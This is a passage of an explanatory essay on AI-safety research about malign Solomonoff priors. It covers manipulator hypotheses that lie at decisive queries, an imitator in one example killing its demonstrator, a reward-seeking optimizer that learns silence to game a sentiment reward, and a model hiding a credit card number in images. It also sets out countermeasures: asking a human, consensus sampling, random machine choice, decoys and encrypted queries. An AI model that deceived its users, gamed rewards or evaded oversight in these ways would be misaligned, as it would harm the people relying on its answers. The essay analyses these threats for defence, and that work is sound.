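Suppose the manipulators have at most 0.1 of the weight. If the totals are 0.6 for action 0 and 0.3 for action 1, action 0 would win even without the manipulators' support, so the algorithm takes it. If the totals are 0.5 and 0.45, the manipulators could be responsible for the difference, so the algorithm asks the human. Kosoy assumes that a predictor without manipulators would be safe and that asking is never dangerous.

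The number of questions has two parts. While the surviving hypotheses have much more than *e* of weight between them, the algorithm asks only when the two sides are almost equal. Each answer then removes about half of the remaining weight, so it takes roughly log₂(1/*e*) questions to bring the total down to about *e*. After that, each question may remove only one hypothesis. Since each survivor has a weight of at least *d*, at most about *e*/*d* of them remain. The total is therefore roughly

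log₂(1/*e*) + *e*/*d*.

If *e* is 2^(−20) and *d* is 2^(−23), the algorithm needs about 20 + 8 = 28 questions. In Christiano's hard case, *e* is (*N* − 1)/*N* and *d* is 1/*N*, so *e*/*d* is *N* − 1, which is the number of questions found above. Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for deterministic hypotheses and humans.

The ratio *e*/*d* expresses the manipulators' starting lead. A 20-bit lead, which was enough for two lies in the camera example, allows none against Kosoy's algorithm, but it could force the human to answer about a million questions.

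| Manipulators' starting lead | *e*/*d* | Time to answer *e*/*d* questions at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 8 | 8 minutes |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 2 years |
| 50 bits | about 10^15 | 2 billion years |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | 2 × 10^24 years |

If the human sometimes acts at random, manipulators can make small changes to the probabilities instead of telling outright lies. Christiano expected the second part of the count to then become *e*²/*d*², which would turn 8 into 64 and 2^100 into 2^200. Cohen was less sure that the algorithm would extend so easily, because probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum.

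### Whether the ratio could be 2^100

Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. Specifying a good model of a person might take a trillion bits, and 100 bits is one ten-billionth of that, so it would hardly be surprising if the honest model took 100 bits more than one that contains manipulators.

Cohen expected most hypotheses to fail early. At least half of the models with more weight than the correct one would probably mispredict the first paragraph the imitator sees. Only models that predict well until they deliberately mispredict would survive this stage, and the number of questions the imitator must ask its human because of them depends on their weight relative to the correct hypothesis. Kosoy's formula has the same two stages.

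Cohen also argued that a large ratio needn't mean many questions, since a single hypothesis with 2^100 times the weight of the correct one can prompt only one question before it is ruled out. Christiano answered that if some manipulators' program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, adding any 100 bits to it gives about 2^100 different programs, each with as much weight as the honest one. If the manipulators in each program lied at a different moment, the human would have to catch them one by one.

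Whether the manipulators would spread their lies out like this depends on their motives. Cohen thought that many would choose the same few moments, because some decisions matter much more than others. A manipulator who lies early only to use up the human's patience gets caught, and any benefit goes to others with different aims. Christiano replied with a case in which the user will answer at most a billion questions and faces more than a billion competent manipulators. If the user guards the best billion opportunities, the rest are left open, and some manipulator should find one. Cohen objected that no opportunity is left open this way, because the imitator decides whether to ask only after the hypotheses have made their predictions.

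Cohen is right about the order of events, so the first manipulator to lie always fails. But that doesn't limit how many manipulators might try. If the user runs out of patience and raises α to get fewer questions, the next lie may succeed. A participant in the discussion suggested that some manipulators might sacrifice themselves because they would rather see another group in control than none. Cohen thought this would be rare, since a world that suited one group would probably contain little that another valued.

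In the exchange about output tapes, Cohen estimated that the manipulators start 66 bits behind. The ratio *e*/*d* is then far below 1, and only the logarithmic part of the count remains. Christiano's worry and Cohen's estimate therefore imply values of *e*/*d* that differ by a factor of about 2^166, and work on the algorithm would not reduce that disagreement.

### Removing the advantage of short bridge rules

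Changing the prior is one way to shrink the ratio. Kosoy at first thought a large ratio would mean that we really were in a simulation, and so had bigger problems than AI. Kosoy later withdrew this, agreeing with Christiano that the anthropic update can give manipulators a much shorter bridge rule even if their hypothesis explains nothing more about physics.

Kosoy proposed a prior that handles bridge rules separately from the laws of physics. It first draws a program for the laws of physics from the universal prior. It then draws a number *n*, with large numbers fairly common, and a random finite automaton with *n* states, which is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between those states. The automaton serves as the bridge rule, turning the physics program's output into predictions. The physics should have a short description but can take a long time to run, while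 the bridge rule can have a long description but must be easy to run. Kosoy hoped that a shorter bridge rule would then give the manipulators no advantage.

Christiano had found a problem with a similar idea. The physics program could describe a giant universe that runs every possible computation, leaving the bridge rule to select the one that the manipulators want. Kosoy answered that this is very unlikely when the bridge rule is a random machine. If selecting the right computation takes a particular machine of *n* states, the chance of finding it inside a random machine of *m* states is roughly *m*^(−*n*). With *m* = 1,000 and *n* = 10, that is 10^(−30), compared with about 1/1,000 for ten bits of an ordinary program.

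This answers the objection about giant universes, but the same formula seems to penalize a long honest bridge rule just as heavily, so it is unclear how much closer the proposal would bring the two sides. Kosoy thought someone should be able to turn the proposal into a theorem, but didn't state one.

More broadly, Christiano worried that bridge rules are only one flaw in the universal prior. The prior also leaves out the anthropic update and depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and manipulators could exploit any flaw the designers overlooked. Christiano preferred a predictor that would notice whatever the agents inside its hypotheses could notice, such as that some decisions matter more than others. Kosoy replied that many flaws wouldn't help the manipulators, because a bias in the prior favours manipulators from universes that fit it, and they would tend to share that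 bias and target other universes like their own.

Kosoy's more ambitious proposal is infra-Bayesian physicalism. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The physicalist version describes the world and the computations that take place in it without starting from any one observer's data, so it needs no bridge rules. Kosoy argues that manipulators' hypotheses would still exist but would lose the astronomical advantage they get from being shorter.

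Christiano agreed that this removes one of the manipulators' advantages, but not the one they gain by concentrating on important decisions. Asking the human works only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the manipulators', which already allows for a billion questions. Christiano saw no reason to think that removing bridge rules would bring it that close. Kosoy asked what a manipulators' hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the honest one couldn't. Kosoy suspected that two agents in the same universe who used the theory would come to agree, but had neither a proof nor a precise statement of this.

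### When the human can't answer in time

Kosoy's assumption that asking is never dangerous fails in the sealed room, because the epidemic continues during the year the colleague needs to answer. Manipulators who would benefit from the delay could cause it just by disagreeing.

Christiano worried about a wider version of this problem, in which manipulators make many systems stop and wait at once. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project that would work out how to organize the others. This reduces the number of systems that could stop at the same time, but the project itself might have to wait for answers.

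Koen Holtman, who also wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, described what happens if the human dies. In his example, the demonstrator keeps a hammer ready to smash the imitator if it misbehaves. There are 10^10 equally likely hypotheses, and all but the correct one contain agents who behave well until the demonstrator looks away and then kill the demonstrator. If the designers set α at 10^(−4), the plausible set has room for only 10,000 hypotheses, so the correct one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. The imitator probably kills the demonstrator without asking.

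After that, the surviving hypotheses disagree about what to do next, so the imitator asks the dead demonstrator and gets no response. Every hypothesis that predicted a response loses its weight. The imitator ends up copying a person who does nothing, as if the demonstrator had meant to die. With α below 10^(−10), all the hypotheses stay in the set and the correct one disagrees with the others, so the imitator asks while the demonstrator is still alive. Holtman accepted that the method works in that case, and the theorem requires such an α. But the designers have to guess *w* to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to do so.

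The later paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives some idea of how much asking is unavoidable. It considers a learner that can ask a mentor for help and whose score at each step is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The scores multiply, so a 99.9% chance at each of 1,000 steps leaves a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that can be learned when mistakes are harmless, the paper's algorithm asks less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

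The agent with "golden handcuffs" that avoids simple new events also needs a mentor less often as time passes. Ebtekar and Cohen show that it hands over control for safety only a limited number of times in total. On average, it spends at most *T*^(2/3) log *T* of its first *T* steps learning from the mentor, up to a constant factor. The share of such steps shrinks towards zero, but the mentor must always remain available.

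Asking the human can't prevent an attack that bypasses the imitator's answers, such as one that works through the physical side effects of running a hypothesis on a real computer. The best remedy Kosoy knew was homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stay encrypted throughout.

### An optimizer built on an ordinary imitator

A 2024 result shows what can go wrong when the imitator averages its hypotheses instead of taking the lowest probability. Developers often train a language model first to imitate human text and then to earn rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitator. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer would expect to collect that the trained system, rather than the imitator, was choosing the actions.

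Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ask whether this penalty would restrain a very capable optimizer if the imitator were a Solomonoff predictor trained on the actions of trusted people. They consider an event that has never happened before and happens now. For any level of expected reward below the maximum, they prove that some policy earns more than that level and has a total KL divergence from the imitator of no more than about

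K(*U*) + K(*E*) + K(*r*) + a constant.

Here K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. *U* is the reward function, *E* is the event, and *r* is a number that combines the target reward with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far.

The proof pairs every hypothesis with a variant that behaves identically until the event happens and then pursues reward. The variant's program is longer by about the number of bits in the formula. Because the two programs make the same predictions until the event, no amount of training data changes their relative weight. If the extra length is 100 bits, the imitator always gives reward-seeking a probability of at least about 2^(−100) after the event. An optimizer with a budget of about 100 bits can therefore switch to seeking reward for the rest of its lifetime, even if the people in the data would never have behaved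 that way.

In these variants, which don't contain anyone who wants to influence the user, the danger comes from an optimizer outside the mixture that searches for behaviour the imitator can't rule out. Such an optimizer could exploit a decisive query that is simple to describe and unlike anything before it. More training data make simple new events rarer, but only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

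They tested part of this reasoning on Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its budget for departing from the base model was 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which the reward system scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agent spent most of its budget on the first few silent turns, after which the base model assigned a high probability to further silence.

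With 10 nats, it did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to force a behaviour that the base model would produce about 1 time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that teachers ignore unhappy students even that often in real conversations.

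The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behaviour that no demonstrator would show. It doesn't test whether the best strategies for earning reward are generally simple because, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, silence is simple for other reasons.

Cohen and colleagues propose the 2021 imitator as a remedy. While the correct hypothesis is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy that stays within a given KL divergence of the imitator therefore stays within the same divergence of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, no finite limit on the divergence allows it. The drawback is that sometimes no policy meets the limit, and the system has to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test this remedy because they knew of no practical way to approximate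 the plausible set.

### Approximating the set, and refusing instead of asking

Ordinary training produces one neural network, not a ranked list of hypotheses. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking the human where they disagree. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same errors, so they might agree on a wrong answer.

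Kosoy also suggested training a predictor on artificial worlds until it learned to abstain when unsure. Hubinger objected that a deceptive model with access to real text could wait for a sign that its trainers can't fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has publicly factored. Kosoy answered that the model couldn't use such a sign if its training worlds were drawn from the same prior as the real world. Hubinger doubted that a competitive system could be trained that way.

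*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more practical method for combining several existing models. The method draws a candidate answer from a model chosen at random and computes the probability each model assigns to it. If *s* of the *k* models are safe, it accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these values divided by the average of all *k*. After *R* failed attempts, it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models, and nobody needs to know which models those are.

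In a small test with 30 prompts, one of three image generators secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a generator at random would produce such a picture a third of the time. The new method never produced one, and the share of prompts it left unanswered fell from 37% with one attempt to none with four. With *s* = 1, the method uses the lowest probability, as the 2021 imitator does, and Kalai and colleagues note that a single hostile model can then block every answer. Limiting how often this happens requires a majority of safe models whose answers overlap. A mixture of all programs has no such majority, because manipulators' programs can be as numerous as any others.

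*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes this method for too often giving no answer and for weakening when an attacker controls the unsafe models. Its alternative keeps a record of failed attempts and excludes models that appear unsafe for the task. That could catch a model that misbehaves repeatedly, but manipulators who plan a single lie would have no recorded failures before telling it.

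In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the plausible set to questions of harm. They take the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the set assigns to an action, and refuse the action if that probability is too high. With high probability, the true risk is never above that figure. They tested this rule in a game with ten actions, in which too large a reward causes an explosion. With a very small α, the system refused almost everything, so it rarely caused an explosion and earned little. With α close to 1, it often caused one. At values in between, it did about as well as a system that averaged all the hypotheses.

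A refusal gives no feedback, so a false warning about the valve would again go untested. Bengio and colleagues recognize that a simple hypothesis could fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from safe actions. They suggest letting a mentor demonstrate that such actions are safe, as Mentee's mentor could do with the valve.

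## A predictor whose universal machine is chosen at random

The cautious imitator relies on asking a human and hides nothing from manipulators. A user with no human to ask could instead try to hide something the manipulators need to know, such as which universal machine the predictor uses or which of its answers will matter.

Manipulators can gain weight by concentrating on users whose universal machine gives the manipulators' universe a short description. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu suggests letting very precise historical data determine the machine, so that anyone who wanted to foresee the choice would have to simulate that history in detail. No group of manipulators would then get its usual large advantage from the anthropic update, and one might hope that no group would care about the decision. Xu presents this as speculation and gives no numbers.

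A government could choose the predictor's universal machine using a century of hourly rainfall readings. It would feed the readings into a hash function, a procedure whose output changes completely if a single reading changes, and use the output to pick a machine from a list. A rough simulation of the century's weather would then not identify the machine any better than a guess.

### What a choice among a million machines removes

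An invented example (not Xu's) shows how much such a choice could achieve. Suppose 2^30 users (about a billion) will consult a Solomonoff predictor about important decisions. They use 2^20 different machines equally often, and each machine gives a short description to a different inhabited universe. If the manipulators in one of these universes can tell who uses their machine, they concentrate on those 2^10 = 1,024 users. Singling out one of them takes 10 bits.

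Now suppose each user draws a machine at random. Any of the billion users might draw the machine that favours a particular group, so the group has to divide its efforts among all of them. Singling out one user now takes 30 bits, which leaves the manipulators 20 bits worse off.

| Manipulators' lead if they know the machine | Their share of the weight | Lead after a draw from 2^20 machines | Their share of the weight |
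|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 99.9% | −10 bits | 0.1% |
| 20 bits | 99.9999% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 30 bits | nearly 100% | 10 bits | 99.9% |
| 150 bits | nearly 100% | 130 bits | nearly 100% |

Choosing the machine at random removes only the advantage that manipulators get from knowing the machine. They keep any advantage that comes from having a short output rule or from ignoring unimportant decisions. Each doubling of the list of possible machines removes at most one more bit of their advantage.

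A group could also gamble by concentrating on 1,024 users anyway. It would keep its full weight with any user who drew its machine, but the chance that at least one does is only about 0.1%.

The user must keep the result of the draw out of the predictor's data, a requirement that Xu doesn't discuss. Suppose a log file in the data records that the user drew machine 417,203. The honest hypothesis gave that number a probability of about one in a million, so it loses 20 bits. The manipulators that this machine favours lose nothing, because they predict 417,203 for every user. That prediction is wrong for nearly every other user, but those users' machines give these manipulators little weight anyway. The log file therefore restores the 20 bits of advantage over the honest hypothesis that the manipulators lost through the draw.

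### Who writes the list

The draw also achieves little if the machines on the list are too similar. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, describes two machines that give one string very different probabilities and all other strings similar ones. The string consists of a million coin flips, and an ordinary machine gives it a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). The other machine prints this string when its program is a single 0. If the program begins with a 1, the machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This gives the string a probability above one half but makes the ordinary machine's programs only one bit longer.

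A list of a million such machines, each favouring a different string, would look varied, but manipulators who specialised in the ordinary machine would lose only one bit whichever machine the user drew.

Müller looked for a natural way to assign probabilities to machines, based on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard for other machines to imitate. A universal machine fed random bits can start to behave like a different machine, then like another, and so on. The share of time this random walk spends at each machine would be that machine's probability. But Müller proved that the walk over all universal machines never settles into stable shares, because it can escape along an endless chain of machines, each of which leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1.

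Some restricted sets of machines do have such probabilities. But relabeling all the outputs by a computable rule produces another set that can equally be called natural, and Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will meet this ambiguity. A uniform choice among a million machines therefore still depends on which machines somebody chose to list. Manipulators could look for users whose lists suit them, just as they look for users whose machines do.

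The draw can also make the honest hypothesis longer. If the drawn machine needs 100 more bits to describe it, the upper bound on the predictor's total log loss rises by 100 bits, and the honest hypothesis may fall further behind the manipulators. More data should eventually make up for this in the ideal predictor. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) points out that computable approximations based on different machines don't always come to agree, so a bad draw might do lasting damage to a computable predictor.

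### Precise history or physical randomness

Xu's proposal assumes that precise history is hard to simulate, but Xu concedes that this may not be true in every universe. Inhabitants of a universe with vast computing power might find it easy. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy warned that it is very dangerous to assume a system can't work out what simulators would do, because the assumption fails as systems become more capable.

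Commenters on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* disagreed about how much computing power manipulators need. One said that the attack works only if understanding the prior's users well enough to control them takes less computing power than using the prior. Another replied that such gaps in computing power are common, since most problems have both slow and fast solutions. The hash function is meant to close this gap, because a good approximation of the rainfall doesn't give a good approximation of the machine.

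However, manipulators already have to reproduce the user's recording, so if the recording includes the rainfall readings, they also know which machine was chosen. To prevent this, the user would have to take the readings from records that the predictor never sees and that are harder to work out than the data it does see.

Choosing the machine with twenty random bits from radioactive decay would avoid this weakness. If the decay is truly random, manipulators who simulate the user's world as often as they like learn only that every machine is equally likely, so the amount of computation needed to simulate history no longer matters. Using historical readings has an advantage over using random bits only if the result leaks into the data. In that case, an honest hypothesis that already determines the rainfall can predict which machine the readings select, so it loses no weight, whereas no hypothesis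 can derive the result of a random draw.

Neither method protects against manipulators who never relied on the machine. The user's own descendants, who might send data from an archive, don't benefit from a machine that favours some other universe, and hiding the machine doesn't hinder them. Even with no information about universal machines, the oracle in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* would have advised humanity to surrender its territory, because the question itself suggested a simulation.

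### Agreements between universes

Xu also assumes that manipulators in different universes can't coordinate, but mentions that acausal trade might let them. In the example with a billion users, a group that acts alone has only a one-in-a-million chance of influencing any particular user, which may not be worth the effort. But if all the groups agree on the same lie, they benefit whichever machine the user draws.

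They could also agree to concentrate on the same 1,024 users. Whichever machine one of these users drew, the group favoured by that machine would have its full weight, as if there had been no draw. The other users would be almost safe. Even without an agreement, every group might target a user with an exceptionally important decision, because each group would pick the most valuable targets for itself.

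Xu doesn't explain how a million groups would reach such a bargain. Each group would have to work out what the others value, and expect them to keep the bargain, without ever observing them.

If the user averaged the predictions of all the machines instead of drawing one, agreement would matter more to the manipulators. Each group would influence only its own machine's millionth of the average, but together the groups would have as much weight as a single group has after a draw. Different lies might partly cancel out, but if all the groups told the same lie, averaging would protect the user no better than drawing.

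Manipulators' interest in one user also depends on what other users do. Xu considers the possibility that civilizations everywhere distrust the universal prior and don't use it, which would leave manipulators with nobody to influence. Manipulators would still have targets if some civilizations don't notice the danger, or have so much computing power that they start using a close approximation as soon as someone thinks of the idea. Users who randomize might even benefit from such civilizations, since those civilizations would be easier targets.

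### Hiding one query among decoys

If the manipulators know which machine was chosen, the user can still try to hide the decisive query among decoys, which are similar queries whose answers the user won't act on. For example, a grain merchant planning one very large purchase could ask for hundreds of price forecasts and use only one.

The following figures have no published source. They assume that the merchant asks the queries in random order and feeds back each answer before asking the next, and that manipulators can't tell the queries apart. As in the camera example, each lie reduces their lead by 10 bits, so a 20-bit lead allows two effective lies and a 150-bit lead allows fifteen.

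| Number of decoys | Chance of misleading the merchant with a 20-bit lead | With a 150-bit lead | With either lead, if nobody checks the decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 99 | 2% | 15% | 100% |
| 999 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

Checked decoys work well against outright lies without requiring the merchant to remove anything from the data. They work less well against small distortions, because the manipulators lose only a few hundredths of a bit on each one. The decoys should also be real questions. If the merchant invents markets and prices and feeds them to the predictor as data, the honest hypothesis has to account for them too, which may make its other forecasts less accurate.

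Asking more questions also creates more opportunities for manipulation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses language models that predict what people would write, but might instead predict what a hostile AI system would. If each sample independently has a probability *p* of coming from such a system, the user should expect the first hostile sample after about 1/*p* samples. If the samples share a cause, they may all be honest or all be hostile, so a majority vote doesn't help. Decoys put to a Solomonoff predictor resemble the second case, since the same manipulators answer all of them. This does no harm while the merchant ignores the answers to the decoys, but a question isn't a safe decoy if its answer could persuade the reader to do something dangerous.

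### Decoys that nobody can check

The last column of the table shows the main difficulty. Manipulators have no reason to answer decoys honestly unless somebody learns the right answers, and the decisive query may differ from the decoys because nobody will learn its answer.

Suppose the government hides its question about nuclear waste among 999 questions about next month's water levels. It can check all the decoys, but the manipulators can pick out the real question by its date. If it asks instead about groundwater at 1,000 sites in 10,000 years, the manipulators can't use the dates to find the real question, but nobody can check any of the answers, so they can lie about all 1,000 sites without losing any of their lead.

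The engineers at the valve face a similar problem. They could ask about a hundred other valves and open them to check the answers. But they would open only valves that couldn't flood the town, and manipulators who understood the plumbing would know which ones those were. The manipulators could therefore tell the decisive query from the decoys, because only the decoys are safe to test.

The user could make this clue less informative by routinely asking other questions that nobody can check, such as what a clerk would have eaten yesterday if the canteen had been closed. The lack of a checkable answer gives the manipulators about 10 bits of evidence if only one query in 1,000 lacks one, but only 1 bit if half of them do. This helps only against manipulators who want to avoid lying unnecessarily. Others could lie whenever nobody will check, since lying about the clerk's lunch does them no harm.

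Decoys are therefore most useful when people will eventually learn the answer to the decisive query and that answer resembles many they learn sooner. The merchant's purchase may be such a case.

### Removing what reveals a query's importance

The user could also leave out information that shows how much depends on the answer. Kosoy's review of Xu's post uses a story to illustrate why this might help. Seven wizards summon a being of great intelligence to save their world. The being wonders why it is the summoned being and not, say, a milkmaid in a nearby village. It concludes that simulators would want to simulate such a being, and starts to serve the simulators' wishes. Kosoy later points out that a milkmaid would find this idea less convincing, because nobody has much reason to target a milkmaid.

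A user who removes signs of importance tries to put the predictor in the milkmaid's position. In the sealed-room example, manipulators needed about 19 bits of evidence to pick out the decisive query. If the user removes clues that supply 9 of those bits, about 1,000 in a million ordinary queries, rather than two, look decisive. Lying about all of these would again lose the manipulators about 10,000 bits, provided the user learned the answers.

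The honest hypothesis may need the same information. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to the right answer about a waste site when the data include the site's location, and 80% when they don't. If those probabilities are accurate, hiding the location raises its chance of error from 1% to 20%. As in the sealed room, the user can more safely leave out how the answer will be used, as long as that use doesn't affect the outcome.

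Manipulators may know that the query is important anyway. If the aliens in Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* simulated the humans to work out their data, they would see the humans delete the revealing lines and see why. Deleting lines hides the query's importance only from agents who know nothing except what the predictor receives.

Deleting details from the data can even help manipulators, because details also count against manipulators who predict them badly. Suppose the honest hypothesis predicts 100 street names with certainty, while the manipulators give each correct name a probability of 90%. The manipulators then lose about 15 bits relative to the honest hypothesis, unless the user deletes the names before giving the data to the predictor.

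Making a query look unimportant may also attract different agents. Xu speculates that some simulated beings might value accurate prediction for its own sake and could dominate forecasts of unimportant matters. Xu is unsure whether they would do any harm, but says they might prefer our universe to become more predictable.

### Older data and invented circumstances

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a related way of withholding data. Its manipulator is a superintelligent AI to which the model assigns some chance of already existing in our world, rather than a manipulator inside a hypothesis about another universe. Developers could train the model only on older data, from a time when such an AI was less likely to exist. This would lower the model's estimate of the danger, but the developers would lose all the newer data and the ability to ask the model about the future.

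They could instead train the model on all the data and ask only about the past. A model trained on data up to 2022 would have to predict what would have happened after a nuclear war in 2020, even though its data show there was none. It might treat the question as a counterfactual, but it might also infer that the scenario is fiction or that someone falsified the record.

Invented circumstances are also risky if a manipulator can fake them. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to there being a hostile AI that can arrange any observation the user might ask about. The user then describes a reassuring situation that has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising naturally. Given that situation, the model assigns about 100 times more probability to the hostile AI having arranged it than to it having arisen naturally. Disguising a decisive query with an elaborate story could therefore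 increase the probability the predictor assigns to manipulation, unless the story is fairly probable in itself.

The same work suggests dividing a large research problem into parts and giving each to a separate run of the model. Each part takes less time in the predicted world, so an AI has less opportunity to take over there. Dividing the problem might also conceal what the parts are for, although that isn't the stated purpose. The user can't safely feed one run's results into the next, because a year's research that appears overnight is a sign of a powerful AI.

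### Encrypting the question

Cryptographers have studied a stricter form of concealment. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* describes a person who wants the value of *f*(*x*) but lacks the power to compute it. The person turns *x* into a disguised input *y*, gets *f*(*y*) from a more powerful party, and uses that to work out *f*(*x*). The powerful party can't infer *x* from *y*.

*Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup, 1991) uses several oracles that can't communicate with each other. For example, suppose a user wants to know the square of 3 modulo 7, where only the remainder after division by 7 counts. The user picks a random number, say 5, and adds it to 3 once, twice and three times. This gives 8, 13 and 18, which are 1, 6 and 4 modulo 7. Three oracles each square one of these numbers and answer 1, 1 and 2. For any quadratic formula, three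 times the first answer minus three times the second plus the third gives the value at the original number. Here the result is 3 − 3 + 2 = 2, which is 3² modulo 7. The number each oracle sees was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6, so none of them learns anything about the 3.

Even with concealment, one lying oracle can make the answer wrong, so Beaver and colleagues have the oracles prove that their answers are correct. Their method uses 2(*n* + 1) isolated oracles for a question of *n* bits and covers a very large class of yes-or-no mathematical questions.

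It is harder to hide a question from a single oracle. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) cites a result by Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian about NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Under a standard assumption, a user with limited computing power can't get one oracle to solve such a problem while hiding everything about the question except its length.

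These methods don't transfer easily to simulated manipulators. Separate copies of a predictor might count as isolated oracles if each received only its own query. But manipulators who have simulated the user's world have already seen the user write down the 3. The user also needs an exact mathematical function, whereas a forecast about groundwater depends on data about a particular place.

### Drawing the decisive query afterwards

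Manipulators can't recognise a decisive query if it becomes decisive only after they have answered. The grain merchant could ask for a forecast every week and, after each answer, use radioactive decay to decide whether to act on it, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. Otherwise, the merchant would watch the price and feed it back to the predictor. This is the counterfactual oracle's random scoring with a scoring rate of 99.9%. Manipulators with a 20-bit lead could tell two effective lies, so their chance of misleading the merchant would be only about 0.2%, however well they had simulated the merchant's world.

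Each forecast would keep its full accuracy, but the merchant would use one only about once in 19 years. Asking about 1,000 towns at once and acting on one chosen at random would avoid the wait. But the merchant would learn the actual prices in the other 999 towns only after buying the grain. Manipulators who cared only about misleading the merchant could lie about every town and accept losing their weight afterwards.

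The draw also can't help the government with its waste, since the manipulators could still lie about every site at no cost.

The merchant must choose a town at random rather than by comparing the forecasts. A merchant who asks about 1,000 towns and invests wherever the forecast is best lets the manipulators decide which answer counts. They can tell the truth about 999 towns and falsely promise an enormous rise in the last one, and the merchant will pick it.
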